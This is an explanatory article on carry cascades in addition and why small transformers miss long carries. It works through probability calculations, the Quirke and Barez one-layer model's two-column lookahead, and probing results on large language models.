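# Long carry cascades and the addition transformers that fail on them

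## Carries, and how a transformer writes a sum

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models, which write text one piece at a time. Researchers also train very small transformers only on addition. The right answer to any sum is easy to compute, and it is clear in advance which sums are hard, so researchers can test theories about what such a network has learned. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) chose addition for that reason in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*.

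Addition is harder for a small transformer when a carry travels through many columns. In 36251 + 42817 = 79068, one column produces a carry, which stops at the next column. In 55555 + 44446 = 100001, the carry from the units column runs through the other four columns and adds a sixth digit to the answer. The second sum is hardly more work for a person with a pencil, but a small transformer can get sums of the first kind right almost every time and still get the second wrong. Quirke and Barez (2023) found this kind of failure in a single-layer model in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*.

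### Three kinds of column

Column addition works from right to left. Number the columns from 0, the units. In each column, add the two digits and whatever carry has come in from the right. The last digit of that total goes into the answer, and if the total is 10 or more, a 1 goes on to the next column. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, write the rule this way, with tᵢ for the sum of the digits in column i and cᵢ for the carry coming in:

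Tᵢ = tᵢ + cᵢ

answer digit sᵢ = Tᵢ mod 10

carry out cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊Tᵢ / 10⌋, with c₀ = 0

Two digits add up to 18 at most, so the total never passes 19 and the carry is always 0 or 1.

A column's digits often determine its outgoing carry, regardless of any incoming one. If they sum to 10 or more, the column always sends a carry. If they sum to 8 or less, it never does, because an incoming 1 brings the total to at most 9. If they sum to exactly 9, the outgoing carry depends on the incoming one. Without an incoming carry, such a nine-column gives the answer digit 9 and sends no carry. With one, the total is 10, so the answer digit is 0 and a 1 goes to the next column on the left. Quirke and colleagues label the three cases 1, 0 and U, for "uncertain". In column 0, the rightmost, a sum of 9 never produces a carry because there is no incoming carry. Designers of electronic adders have long used much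 the same division, between columns that generate a carry and columns that propagate one.

To find the carry into any column, you can scan right to the first column whose digits don't sum to nine. That column alone determines the carry, however far away it is.

Here is 555 + 448, worked from the units up:

| Column | Digits | Digit sum | Carry in | Total | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
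| 0 (units) | 5 + 8 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 (tens) | 5 + 4 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 5 + 4 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry comes out of the leftmost column, so it becomes a new leading digit, and the answer is 1003. If the 8 were a 4, the units column would sum to 9, no column would produce a carry, and the answer would be 999. Changing that one digit of the question changes every digit of the answer (from 1003 to 0999, if both are written with four digits).

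### Carry count and cascade length

A carry cascade is a carry that starts in one column and passes through one or more nine-columns directly above it. Its length is the number of nine-columns it passes through, so 555 + 448 has a cascade of length 2 and 55555 + 44446 has one of length 4.

Cascade length differs from the number of carries. In 999 + 999 = 1998, all three columns carry, but there is no cascade because each has a digit sum of 18 and would carry without receiving one. In 555 + 445 = 1000, all three columns also carry, but the tens and hundreds columns each have a digit sum of 9 and carry only because they receive one, so the cascade length is 2.

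The distinction matters because some studies control the number of carries but not the length of cascades. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) balanced their training data so that three-digit sums with 0, 1, 2 and 3 carries each made up about a quarter of 10,000 examples. This guards against trouble with ordinary carries, but if the digits in the three-carry group are otherwise random, only about one sum in thirty there has a cascade of length 2.

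Papers also differ in what they call a "cascade". Baeumel and colleagues use the word for 147 + 255 = 402, where the carry from the units passes through a single nine-column, a length of 1. Quirke and Barez treat 45 + 55, also of length 1, as a simple case and use "cascade" only for sums such as 445 + 555, where the length is 2.

### What happens inside the network

A transformer reads a number as a row of tokens, the units into which it divides text, rather than as a quantity. In the small addition models, each digit and each sign is one token, so the question "54321+77779=" is twelve tokens long and the answer, 132100, adds six more.

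For every token, the network keeps a vector, a list of numbers that at first represents only that token and its position. A stack of layers then adds to these vectors. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that attention mostly moves information between positions and the MLP transforms the information that has arrived.

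For each position, an attention head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one. It then mixes information from those positions in those proportions and adds the mixture to the current position's vector. A layer usually has several heads running in parallel. The MLP is a small network that computes an update from the vector at one position and adds it to that vector. The same MLP runs at every position, each time using only that position's vector.

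In an addition problem, the two digits of a column are separated in the text (six tokens apart in a five-digit sum), so attention has to bring them together at one position before an MLP can combine them. Attention also has to bring in information about carries from lower columns. All the heads in a layer read the previous layer's output, so none of them can use the result of another head in the same layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps the model can perform before it has to produce an answer digit. A one-layer model can gather information once with attention and then compute on it once with its MLP.

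After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token. A program picks a token, usually the most likely one, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next digit. Each run of the network is called a forward pass. The model can read the digits it has already written, but it cannot change them.

### Highest digit first or lowest digit first

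A transformer that writes ordinary text has to produce the answer to a sum in the order people read it, starting with the highest digit immediately after the equals sign. Quirke and Barez point out that this rules out the method taught in school, which starts with the units.

The problems 555 + 444 and 555 + 445 differ only in their last digit, but their answers, padded to four digits, are 0999 and 1000. To get both right, a model that writes the answer from the highest digit down must follow the carry through every column before it writes anything. Lee and colleagues state a general lemma that any algorithm that outputs digits in this order needs access to all the digits of both numbers from its first output on.

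The lemma describes the worst case, though, and most sums are far from it. In 36251 + 42817, the leading digits sum to 7, so no carry can leave the top column. The next column sums to 8, so it can't send a carry into the top column. Those two columns fix the leading 7 of the answer, whatever digits the other three contain. A model's lookahead is the number of lower columns it uses when it writes a digit, and here a lookahead of one is enough. A model can do very well on ordinary sums without learning to trace a carry back to the column where it started.

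Writing the answer backwards removes the demand. For 555 + 448 the model would write 3001, starting with the units. A second lemma from Lee and colleagues says that each step then needs only the column's two digits and the carry from the column before. The model never has to write that carry down, because it can work it out from the previous column's two digits and answer digit, however long the cascade. When it is about to write the hundreds digit, for example, the tens digits are 5 and 4, which make 9, but the answer digit for the tens is 0. A carry must therefore have come into the tens column, making 10 and sending a carry into the hundreds.

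Lee and colleagues tested both orders on a transformer with six layers and about 10.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), using numbers of up to three digits. With answers in the usual order, accuracy levelled off at a little over 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, it rose sharply between 1,000 and 4,000 examples and reached nearly 100%. A model that wrote out each column's sum and carry before the answer did better still, needing only 2,000 examples.

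Part of the gap between the two orders may come from a marker symbol that the researchers put at both ends of each reversed example but not the ordinary ones. They used the marker in place of padding the numbers with zeros, which had helped in both formats. Cascades also can't explain all of the ordinary-order model's difficulty, since only about 9% of random three-digit sums contain a cascade of any length.

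In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) later trained a network of about the same size to add four numbers below 1,000, and it converged faster when the answer was written in the ordinary order. The reversed model still learned the thousands digit first and the units last, although it had to write the units first. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the model did no better than guessing on the lower digits. This does not overturn the earlier result, because adding four numbers is a different task (a carry can be anything from 0 to 3) and the training set of a million examples was far larger. It does suggest that training may not find the easier method that reversing the answer makes possible.

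### Scores and interventions

The usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of sums in which every digit of the answer is right. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) graded large language models this way, ignoring commas and surrounding words.

Per-digit accuracy is the share of sums in which a particular answer digit, such as the hundreds digit, is right, and it helps locate a fault. For example, a model with a lookahead of one that treats an unresolved nine-column as sending no carry would answer 555 + 448 with 0903 instead of 1003. The units and tens are right and the two higher digits are wrong, so the failure starts at the hundreds, where the carry had to come from two columns away. Training uses a smoother measure, the loss, which for each answer digit is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct digit. A confident wrong digit adds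 a lot to the loss, but if such digits are rare enough, they barely change the average.

None of these measures shows how the network reached its answer. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, which Barez and colleagues define as a set of components and connections that jointly contribute to some behaviour. Both standard tests of a proposed circuit alter the network while it runs.

Ablation replaces the output of one part of a network with zeros, or with that part's average output over many inputs, to see which answers then fail. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) slightly prefer the average in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

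Activation patching is more selective, since it replaces an internal value with the value from another input. For example, a researcher can run the model on 555 + 448, save the output of one attention head, and then run the model on 555 + 444 with that head's output overwritten by the saved one. If the first answer digit flips from 0 to 1, the head's output was enough to signal that a carry had reached that digit. Patching in the other direction, from the sum without the carry into the sum with it, tests whether the 1 depends on that head.

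Heimersheim and Nanda warn that answering one of these questions does not settle the other. A patch can also detect only the parts that respond to the difference between the two inputs, so it misses a head that does the same thing in both sums, even if that head is essential. And if two heads deliver the same carry, removing either one leaves the answer correct, so an experimenter who tests heads one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

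## How seldom random sums contain long cascades

If a model fails only on long cascades, its score on a random test depends on how many the test contains. Anyone can calculate that count before training a model, and for long numbers it is practically zero.

### The chance of a cascade

Suppose both numbers are drawn uniformly from 0 to 99999, or from a longer range of the same kind. Each digit is then equally likely to be any of the ten, independently of the others, so each column holds one of 100 equally likely pairs. Ten of those pairs, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0, sum to 9. A digit d reaches a sum of 10 or more with exactly d possible partners (7 does so with the seven digits from 3 to 9), so 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 pairs always carry, and the other 45 never do. A column therefore always carries with probability 0.45, is a nine-column with probability 0.10, and never carries with probability 0.45.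 *Combinatorics of Balanced Carries* (Diaconis and Fulman, 2013) gives the probability that a column always carries in any base b as 1/2 − 1/(2b), which is 0.25 in binary.

For a cascade of length at least m to start in a given column, that column has to carry by itself and the m columns directly above it all have to be nine-columns. The columns are independent, so the probability is

0.45 × 10⁻ᵐ

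as long as there are m columns above. Each extra column makes the cascade ten times rarer.

A full-length cascade, as in 55555 + 44446, starts in the units and runs through all the other columns, so in an n-digit sum its length is n − 1. The formula gives these figures:

| Digits | Chance of a full-length cascade | Expected in 10,000 random sums | Expected in 1,000,000 random sums |
|---|---|---|---|
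| 5 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.45 | 45 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000045 | 0.00045 |
| 20 | 4.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

With ten digits, a tester would need about 2.2 billion random sums to expect one full-length cascade. With twenty digits, a computer checking a billion sums a second would need about 700 years to expect one.

Shorter cascades are more common, partly because they have more places to start: n − m columns have at least m columns above them. Adding up the chances for all those columns slightly overstates the total, because it counts a sum with two cascades twice. Izsak and Pippenger (2008), in *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants*, correct for this in binary, and their method carries over to decimal. A cascade of length at least m occupies a block of m + 1 columns. Two overlapping blocks can't both hold one, since some column would have to sum to 9 and to 10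 or more at once, and blocks that don't overlap are independent. Writing q for 0.45 × 10⁻ᵐ, the chance that an n-digit sum contains at least one such cascade is

(n − m) q − C(n − 2m, 2) q² + C(n − 3m, 3) q³ − …

where C(a, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from a, and is zero when a is smaller than j. For short cascades this comes to:

| Cascade length at least | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits |
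|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4% | 35.1% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 1.35% | 3.57% | 7.86% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 0.315% | 0.763% |
| 4 | 0.0045% | 0.027% | 0.072% |

Quirke and colleagues put the frequency of the "deepest-cascade class" among ten-digit questions at about 3 in 10,000. Full-length cascades are several hundred thousand times rarer, so the class must be much broader than those alone. Its frequency is close to that of cascades of length 4 or more, which is 2.7 in 10,000.

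### How often a short lookahead fails

Imagine an adder with a lookahead of L that assumes no carry is coming whenever all L columns are nine-columns. It gets a digit wrong exactly when a carry does come through them from further right, which means that it fails on every sum with a cascade of length L or more and on no others. Its failure rate is about

(n − L) × 0.45 × 10⁻ᴸ

For five digits and a lookahead of 2, this gives 3 × 0.45 × 0.01 = 1.35%. For ten digits and a lookahead of 3, it gives 7 × 0.45 × 0.001, or about 0.3%. Both rates are calculated for an imaginary adder, though the first is close to the 1.26% error rate that Quirke and colleagues measured for a one-layer, five-digit model.

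The short formula is accurate only when the lookahead L is at least 2. When L is 1, it double counts so much that for twenty digits it gives 85.5%, while the true figure is 60.0%. When L is 0, it gives more than 100% for any sum of three or more digits.

An adder that defaults to a carry when its lookahead is too short to determine one fails on long runs of columns that sum to 9 when no carry enters them. With five digits and a lookahead of 2, its failure rate is 1.45%. This is slightly worse than defaulting to no carry, because a units column that sums to 9 also sends no carry.

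For ten-digit sums, a lookahead of 3 is enough to clear a 99% pass mark, such as the one used by AdderBoard, a leaderboard for very small addition transformers. A lookahead of 7 fails on about one random sum in seven million, and only a lookahead of 10 is always right. Sums that need more than 7 columns of lookahead are just as rare in random training data, so a network trained on it has almost nothing to gain from learning to use the last three columns.

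### Why longer numbers hardly help

Longer numbers make a random test harder because they leave room for longer cascades, but the difficulty grows very slowly with length. Computer engineers worked this out in the 1940s, when they had to decide how much time a machine should allow for carries.

In *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann (1946) planned a machine for numbers of 40 binary digits. In the worst case 39 carries would follow one another, and they thought it clearly inefficient to allow 39 times as long for carrying as for adding the digits. They proved that the longest carry in a sum of two random n-digit binary numbers has an average length of at most log₂ n. For 40 digits the actual average is 4.62, which is a cascade length of 3.62 because they also counted the column where the carry starts.

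For decimal numbers, the core of their proof is that a random sum of n-digit numbers contains a cascade of length m or more with probability at most n × 0.45 × 10⁻ᵐ. This bound rules nothing out until 10ᵐ passes 0.45n, when it drops below 1. Each further column then makes it ten times smaller. The longest cascade that a random sum is likely to contain therefore grows by only one column when the number of digits grows tenfold.

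Donald Knuth found a much more exact formula in 1978, and Pippenger (2002), in *Analysis of Carry Propagation in Addition*, later derived it by elementary methods. It concerns an addition method from the 1946 report. The method adds every column without carrying, writes the carries as a second number, adds that number in the same way, and repeats until no carries are left. Grübel and Reimers (2001), in *On the Number of Iterations Required by Von Neumann Addition*, quote Knuth's average number of rounds for random n-digit numbers in base b. Leaving out a small periodic term and an error that vanishes as n grows, it is

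log_b n + γ / ln b + 1/2 + log_b((b − 1)/2)

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The number of rounds is the length of the longest cascade plus two, as Heuberger and Prodinger, in *Carry Propagation in Signed Digit Representations*, explain. In base 10, then, the average longest cascade is about log₁₀ n − 0.6. That is 0.4 columns for ten-digit numbers, 1.4 for hundred-digit numbers and 5.4 for numbers with a million digits.

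Grübel and Reimers prove that the spread around this average stays essentially the same however large n becomes, apart from small periodic changes in the distribution's shape. Very long numbers therefore don't produce a useful number of cascades far longer than average.

Decimal cascades are also much shorter than binary ones, because only a tenth of decimal columns pass on an incoming carry, compared with half of binary columns. In random sums of 40-digit decimal numbers, the longest cascade averages only about 1 column.

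*Carries, Combinatorics, and an Amazing Matrix* (Holte, 1997) describes the carries in a random sum as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. A column produces a carry with probability 0.45 if it receives none and 0.55 if it receives one. The difference, 0.10, is the chance of a nine-column and, in Holte's terms, the second eigenvalue of the matrix of these probabilities. Over k columns the difference shrinks to 10⁻ᵏ, because the incoming carry affects the final one only if all k are nine-columns. A carry into the first of three columns therefore changes the probability of a carry out of the third by 0.001.

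In the long run, half of all columns carry, so random sums have many carries even though they have few cascades. Holte's example adds two fifty-digit numbers from a table of random digits. Of the 50 columns, 23 produce a carry, but 22 of those would have done so even without an incoming carry. The sum contains a single cascade, of length 1, so a model could get all 50 columns right with a lookahead of 2.

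Designers of adders still take advantage of this rarity. *DoT*, a method for adding very large numbers in *Leveraging SIMD for Accelerating Large-number Arithmetic* (2026), handles carries in a separate phase that runs only when a rare cascade occurs. One design in the 1946 report repeats the carrying step until a circuit detects that no carries remain. A typical addition is fast, and one with a long cascade takes longer but is still correct. A transformer has no such slower procedure unless training has built an equivalent into its layers.

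### A million sums without an error

Suppose a model answers a million random sums and gets every one right. This doesn't prove a failure rate of zero, since a model that fails once in ten million sums would usually pass too. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent sums is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

The chance that a model makes no error in a million random sums falls to 2.5% when its error rate p is about 3.69 in a million. This rate is the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval (Clopper–Pearson), which allows a 2.5% risk of error on each side. A one-sided upper limit puts the whole 5% on that side and is about 3 in a million. Quirke and colleagues report the interval from 0 to 3.69 in a million for their five-digit and ten-digit models that made no error in a million questions.

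The limit is sound and strong for random sums, but it constrains the failure rate on a rare class of sums much less, because each class affects the overall failure rate only in proportion to how often it appears. A ten-digit adder that failed on every full-length cascade and nothing else would have a failure rate of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 8,000 times below the limit. It would complete a random test of a million sums without an error more than 99.9% of the time.

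The 95% upper limit on the failure rate for a class of sums depends on how many sums from that class the test contained. With five digits, a million random sums include about 45 full-length cascades, and 45 correct answers out of 45 give an upper limit of about 8% for such sums. That limit is useful but far weaker than the 3.69 in a million for random sums overall. With ten digits, the same test contains about 270 cascades of length 4 or more, 22 of length 5 or more and two of length 6 or more. For length 7 or more the expected number is 0.135, so about seven tests in eight contain none. If a test contains no sums from a class, the upper limit for that class is 100%, even if every answer on the test is correct.

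A tester would need about 100 billion random sums to bring the limit for full-length ten-digit cascades down to the 8% that a million sums give for five digits. Deliberately constructing 45 of these ten-digit cascades would give the same limit.

A failure that almost never appears in a test can still matter in practice, because the numbers in use may not resemble the numbers in the test.

### Sums that are not random

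Long cascades remain rare even if only one of the two numbers is random. Whatever digit the other number has in a column, exactly one of the ten possible digits brings the sum to 9, so the chance of a nine-column is still 0.10. The starting column's chance of carrying is highest when the fixed digit is 9, at 0.9. The chance of a cascade of length m or more from a given column is therefore at most 0.9 × 10⁻ᵐ, twice the usual figure. Cascades become common only when the two numbers are related or neither has random digits.

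Ordinary arithmetic has such pairs, though the examples here come from reasoning about how people use numbers, not from counts of real records. Prices often end in 99, and adding a few cents to one starts a cascade. Adding any amount from 1 to 9 cents to 19.99 gives a cascade of length 2, as in 19.99 + 0.05 = 20.04. Adding two prices that end in 99 doesn't cause a cascade in the last two columns, because 9 + 9 carries without needing a carry from the right.

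A five-digit counter that goes up by one produces a full-length cascade when it rolls over, at 99999 + 1. This happens once in 100,000 steps, while random five-digit sums produce a full-length cascade 4.5 times in 100,000 on average. But a counter that keeps running will always reach the rollover, so a model that fails there will fail on every counter of the same length.

Round totals raise the frequency of long cascades most. If two amounts add up to 100.00, such as 37.45 and 62.55, the last digits sum to 10 and every other column sums to 9, unless the amounts end in zero. Examples of such pairs are a price and the change from a banknote, or the two parts of a fixed budget. Of all the ways to split 100.00 into two amounts, 90% produce a cascade of length 3, the longest possible in a four-digit sum, compared with 0.045% of random four-digit sums, or about one in 2,200.

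## A one-layer model that loses the carry

The imaginary adder with a lookahead of 2 has a close counterpart among trained networks. In work presented at ICLR 2024, Quirke and Barez trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers, and it drops carries that have to pass through two or more nine-columns. They were following up on Nanda and Lieberum, who noticed in 2022 that a transformer learning five-digit addition has a distinct loss curve for each answer digit, but did not identify the circuits responsible.

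Pairs of five-digit numbers give 10 billion possible addition questions. The model trained on about 1.8 million of them (an appendix to the paper says 1.5 million), which is less than 0.02%. It still had a low loss on other questions, so it can't simply have memorised answers. To speed up training, Quirke and Barez had adjusted their data generator to produce more cascades than random sums contain, but the model still failed on cascades.

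### How the model works out the thousands digit

Quirke and Barez first listed the sub-tasks that any correct method of addition has to perform. Three of them concern a single column:

- Base Add finds the last digit of the column's sum, ignoring any carry from the right.
- Make Carry 1 checks whether the column sums to 10 or more.
- Make Sum 9 checks whether it sums to exactly 9.

Two more sub-tasks combine columns. Use Carry 1 adds a carry that the next column to the right produces by itself. Use Sum 9 handles a carry that arrives through a nine-column, so every cascade needs it. Quirke and Barez expected a network to learn Base Add early, because every digit needs it and it cuts the loss by about half. They expected the network to learn Use Sum 9 late, because it depends on the other sub-tasks and cuts the loss by only about 5%.

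They then looked at which digits each attention head attends to. When the model is about to write the thousands digit, each head attends to the two digits of one column:

| Head | Column it reads | Information it supplies | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum head | 3 (thousands) | Last digit of the column's sum | 10 |
| Neighbour head | 2 (hundreds) | Carry, nine or neither | 3 |
| Far head | 1 (tens) | Carry or no carry | 2 |

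(The head names are descriptive labels; Quirke and Barez number the heads.) The MLP then combines the three results. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, each with one correct answer digit. The rule is to take the digit from the sum head and add 1 if column 2 sums to 10 or more, or if column 2 sums to 9 and column 1 sums to 10 or more. If the total is 10, the model outputs 0.

For the hundreds digit, each head moves one column to the right and the model applies the same rule again. The model therefore uses a column's digits at up to three successive steps, twice to check for a possible carry and once to compute their own sum. It keeps no intermediate results from one answer digit to the next.

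The attention patterns show which columns the heads read, and ablations support the role of the sum head, but the idea that the MLP works as a table of 60 cases is an inference. Quirke and Barez point out that the MLP is large enough to store such a table without interference between entries, but say they have not proven by experiment that it does.

### Why 45 + 55 works and 445 + 555 fails

In 45 + 55, the difficult digit is the leading 1 of 100. The hundreds column contains only zeros, the tens sum to 9 and the units sum to 10. The model reads exactly these three columns to write the hundreds digit, so it can detect that the carry from the units passes through the tens.

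In 445 + 555, the carry has one more column to cross before it reaches the thousands digit. The neighbour head detects that column 2 sums to 9, so the result depends on whether column 1 sends a carry. Column 1 also sums to 9, but the far head distinguishes only between "carry" and "no carry", so it outputs "no carry", just as it would for a sum of 3. None of the three heads is reading the units column, where the carry starts, so the model adds no carry and writes 0 in the thousands place.

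The model gets the three lower digits right. The hundreds column sums to 9, and from there the model can detect both the nine in the tens and the carry in the units, so it adds 1 and writes 0. The full rule gives 000000 for 445 + 555 instead of 001000. If the leading digits follow the same rule, it gives 099001 for 55555 + 44446 instead of 100001. Both answers are 1,000 too low because the model loses the carry into the thousands column.

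These wrong answers come from applying the rule by hand. Quirke and Barez report that the loss is low on sums such as 45 + 55 and high on sums such as 445 + 555.

### How Quirke and Barez found the fault

The first sign of trouble appeared in the training curves. Quirke and Barez sorted the training data into three groups, according to whether a digit needed only Base Add, also needed Use Carry 1, or needed Use Sum 9 as well, and plotted the loss for each group. For the middle digits, the Base Add loss dropped quickly and the Use Carry 1 loss followed after a delay. The Use Sum 9 loss stayed much noisier than either.

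Cascades can explain the noise. Each training batch had 64 sums, and 64 random sums contain on average about 0.9 cascades of length 2 or more. Even with extra cascades in the data, one batch might have several and the next none, so the loss of a model that fails on them will jump up and down. Within the Use Sum 9 group, Quirke and Barez found low loss on the simple cases and high loss on the longer cascades.

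The rule for the thousands digit predicts this division, because it can follow a carry through one nine-column but not through two. In their introduction, Quirke and Barez say that analysis predicted the failure and experiments then proved it. They probably didn't make the prediction blind, since the noisy curves already pointed to the same sums. But the rule also gives the exact length at which cascades start to fail, which the curves could not show.

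Quirke and Barez also wrote more than 100 test questions by hand, including cascades such as 123 + 877 and 81818 + 18182, and kept them all out of training. Using these questions and 64 random ones, they switched off all three heads at one step of the answer and recorded which digits came out wrong.

Some of the errors in the ablation results give further evidence about the fault. When the researchers switched off the heads at the step for the tens digit, most of the wrong answers had only the tens digit wrong. But 11 of the answers they list had an error in a higher digit, which the model had predicted before that step, so the intact model must make those errors too. The same is true of 19 answers in the run for the units digit, though some errors probably appear twice because the two runs used the same questions. All 30 errors are in the thousands, ten-thousands or leading digit. A lookahead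 of 2 predicts none in the hundreds, because that digit has only two columns to its right and the rule covers both.

One table in the appendix is hard to reconcile with regular failures on cascades. It gives a final training loss below 0.001 for Use Sum 9, the lowest of the three groups, and 0.021 for Base Add, the highest. Quirke and Barez call these values not very informative because the groups differ so much in size. Base Add makes up 61% of the enriched training data, Use Carry 1 33% and Use Sum 9 only 6%. If the losses come from a single final batch, that batch may have contained no long cascade.

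### What the ablations show

To test what each head does, Quirke and Barez used questions that need only Base Add and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average. The loss rose from 0.05 to 0.08 without either the neighbour head or the far head, and to 3.7 without the sum head.

Because the loss is a negative logarithm, a loss of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the correct digit, and 0.08 to about 92%. A loss of 3.7 corresponds to about 2.5%, well below the 10% that a random guess among ten digits would give. An appendix reports the same pattern in a similar experiment, with losses of 0.016 and 0.062 for two of the heads and 4.712 for the other.

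This is good evidence that one head supplies the column's own sum, but much weaker evidence about the other two, since heads that detect carries should hardly matter on questions without carries. Quirke and Barez also report that removing the neighbour head affected the loss more than removing the far head, which fits the proposed roles. The hundreds column carries on its own in 45% of random sums, but it carries because of the tens column in only 4.5%, when the hundreds digits sum to 9 and the tens column carries. Ablating the far head on a set of sums like 45 + 55 would test its role more directly.

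In another experiment, Quirke and Barez replaced the model's internal values at each position in the text. Replacing them before the equals sign had little effect, but replacing them at the equals sign or at any of the next five positions raised the loss to between 4 and 14 times their threshold. They conclude that the model does all its work in those six steps, although they think it could have started on the carries while still reading the second number.

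In a one-layer model, however, starting early would be useless because there is no second layer to use what the first computed at other positions. The result therefore follows from the architecture and would hold for any one-layer model, whatever method it learned.

A second training run further supports the general account. Quirke and Barez trained another one-layer model with a different random seed, a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and an answer format that begins with a plus sign. It developed a similar attention pattern and, like the first model, handled simple cases of Use Sum 9 but failed on cascades. Models for ten and fifteen digits also showed the same staircase of heads moving from column to column.

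### The calculated and the measured failure rate

If the rule is right, the model, with a lookahead of 2, should fail on 1.35% of random five-digit sums, or 13,500 in a million.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, put the accuracy of the one-layer model at about 99%. A 2026 version of the paper, retitled *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, lists a five-digit model with one layer and three heads that failed on 12,621 of a million questions (95% confidence interval for the failure rate: 1.24% to 1.28%). This is a newly trained model of the same shape, so the comparison tests the rule on a model similar to the original.

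The comparison makes sense only if the test questions were random, and Quirke and colleagues report using a million questions but not how they drew them. The score suggests they were random. In training, Quirke and colleagues modified 60% of the questions to include rare cases, which for addition meant making a random subset of columns sum to 9. If each column had an even chance of selection, an adder with a lookahead of 2 would fail on about 13% of such data, ten times the measured rate.

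If the test was random, a lookahead of 1 would give a failure rate of 17.4%, a lookahead of 2 a rate of 1.35%, and a lookahead of 3 a rate of 0.09%. The measured rate of 1.26% is clearly closest to the prediction for 2. But the model failed on about 880 fewer sums than the rule predicts, and the confidence interval excludes 1.35%, so chance can't explain the difference. The model must get some sums right that the rule gets wrong.

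A possible explanation is that the model has a better method for the first two answer digits. Quirke and Barez assume that it does, but they did not work out the details. They noticed that the model learns the ten-thousands digit faster than the middle digits and uses all three heads at the equals sign, which the rule doesn't require. If the leading digit had a full lookahead of 3 and the other digits kept a lookahead of 2, the failure rate would be 0.90%. The measured rate is much nearer to 1.35%, so any such advantage is probably small or applies only to some combinations of digits.

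The total also doesn't show which sums failed. A model that solved a good share of the cascades but made a few thousand mistakes on ordinary sums could have the same score. Ruling that out would require sorting the 12,621 failures by cascade length.

### The answer 0901

An example in the 2026 version seems to contradict a lookahead of 2. It illustrates the fault with 555 + 446, which is 1001, and gives the wrong answer as 0901. The rule gives 0001, because a lookahead of 2 from the hundreds place includes the carry from the units. The 9 in the hundreds place implies a lookahead of only 1 for that digit, as in the answer 0903 for 555 + 448.

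The model can't compute the hundreds digit this way in general. If it did, it would also get 45 + 55 wrong, because the tens and units columns pose the same problem. It would fail whenever column 1 sums to 9 and column 0 sends a carry, which happens in 4.5% of random sums, more than three times the total error rate measured.

The model could still have a shorter lookahead in some special cases, for instance when the hundreds column sums to 9, as in 555 + 446. Exact-match accuracy would not reveal this, because the model already gets the thousands digit of such a sum wrong, and a second wrong digit would not add to the number of failures. None of the 30 errors in the original model's ablation runs was in the hundreds digit, which is evidence against a shorter lookahead, but that was a different model and a small set of questions. The example may also be a simplified illustration and not a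 recorded answer. Either way, it gives no reason to change the estimate of 2 for the model as a whole. Per-digit accuracy on a few hundred sums like 555 + 446 would show whether the lookahead is shorter in these cases.

### Why the model stops at two columns

Quirke and Barez suggest that the model fails because it is small and has to produce the answer immediately after the question. They assume that these limits prevent it from carrying out both Use Carry 1 and Use Sum 9 accurately, so it learns the common case properly and the rare one only in part. None of their experiments tests this explanation.

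Frequency is a plausible part of the explanation. On random sums, increasing the lookahead from 1 to 2 corrects about 16% of all answers, while increasing it from 2 to 3 corrects little more than 1%, so there is much less to gain in training from using the third column. But frequency can't explain all of it, because Quirke and colleagues found that adding more cascades to the training data sped up training without lowering the final loss.

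Their other attempts help to narrow down which resource is missing. They gave the one-layer model four or five heads instead of three, but this did not lower the loss. Neither did replacing the equals sign with the word "equals", which adds several positions between the end of the question and the first answer digit. The extra positions could hardly have helped a one-layer model, for the same reason that an early start on the carries would not. The smallest change that lowered the loss significantly was adding a second layer, with three heads in each layer; two heads in each were not enough.

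A single layer could in principle be built to add correctly. Suppose a head gave the digits in each column a tenth of the weight of the digits in the column to its left. Its output would be proportional to the sum of everything to the right of the current column, and the MLP would only have to check whether that sum was large enough to produce a carry. But for the leading digit of a five-digit sum, the MLP would have to distinguish 99,999 from 100,000, which requires an extremely sharp threshold. Training might well settle on the two-column rule long before it found anything so precise.

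## Short lookahead and carry errors in large language models

Large language models have dozens of layers, so unlike the one-layer model, they could in principle gather information over many steps and follow a carry through many columns. But when they write an answer directly, several of them seem to look only one column ahead, less far than the one-layer model does.

### A lookahead of one column

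Baeumel and colleagues tested four open models. Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B write one digit per token, and Llama-3-8B can write three. The models had to complete prompts such as "147 + 255 =" without writing out intermediate steps.

Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a value from a network's internal vectors, to find out what a model has computed when it is about to write the hundreds digit. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes recovered the answer's hundreds digit well and its tens digit less well. They recovered the units digit less than 24% of the time in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing.

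This suggests that the units have little influence on the hundreds digit, but the evidence is indirect. The hundreds digit depends on the carry from the units column, and a model could represent that carry without representing the units digit of the answer. A probe for the carry itself would be a better test.

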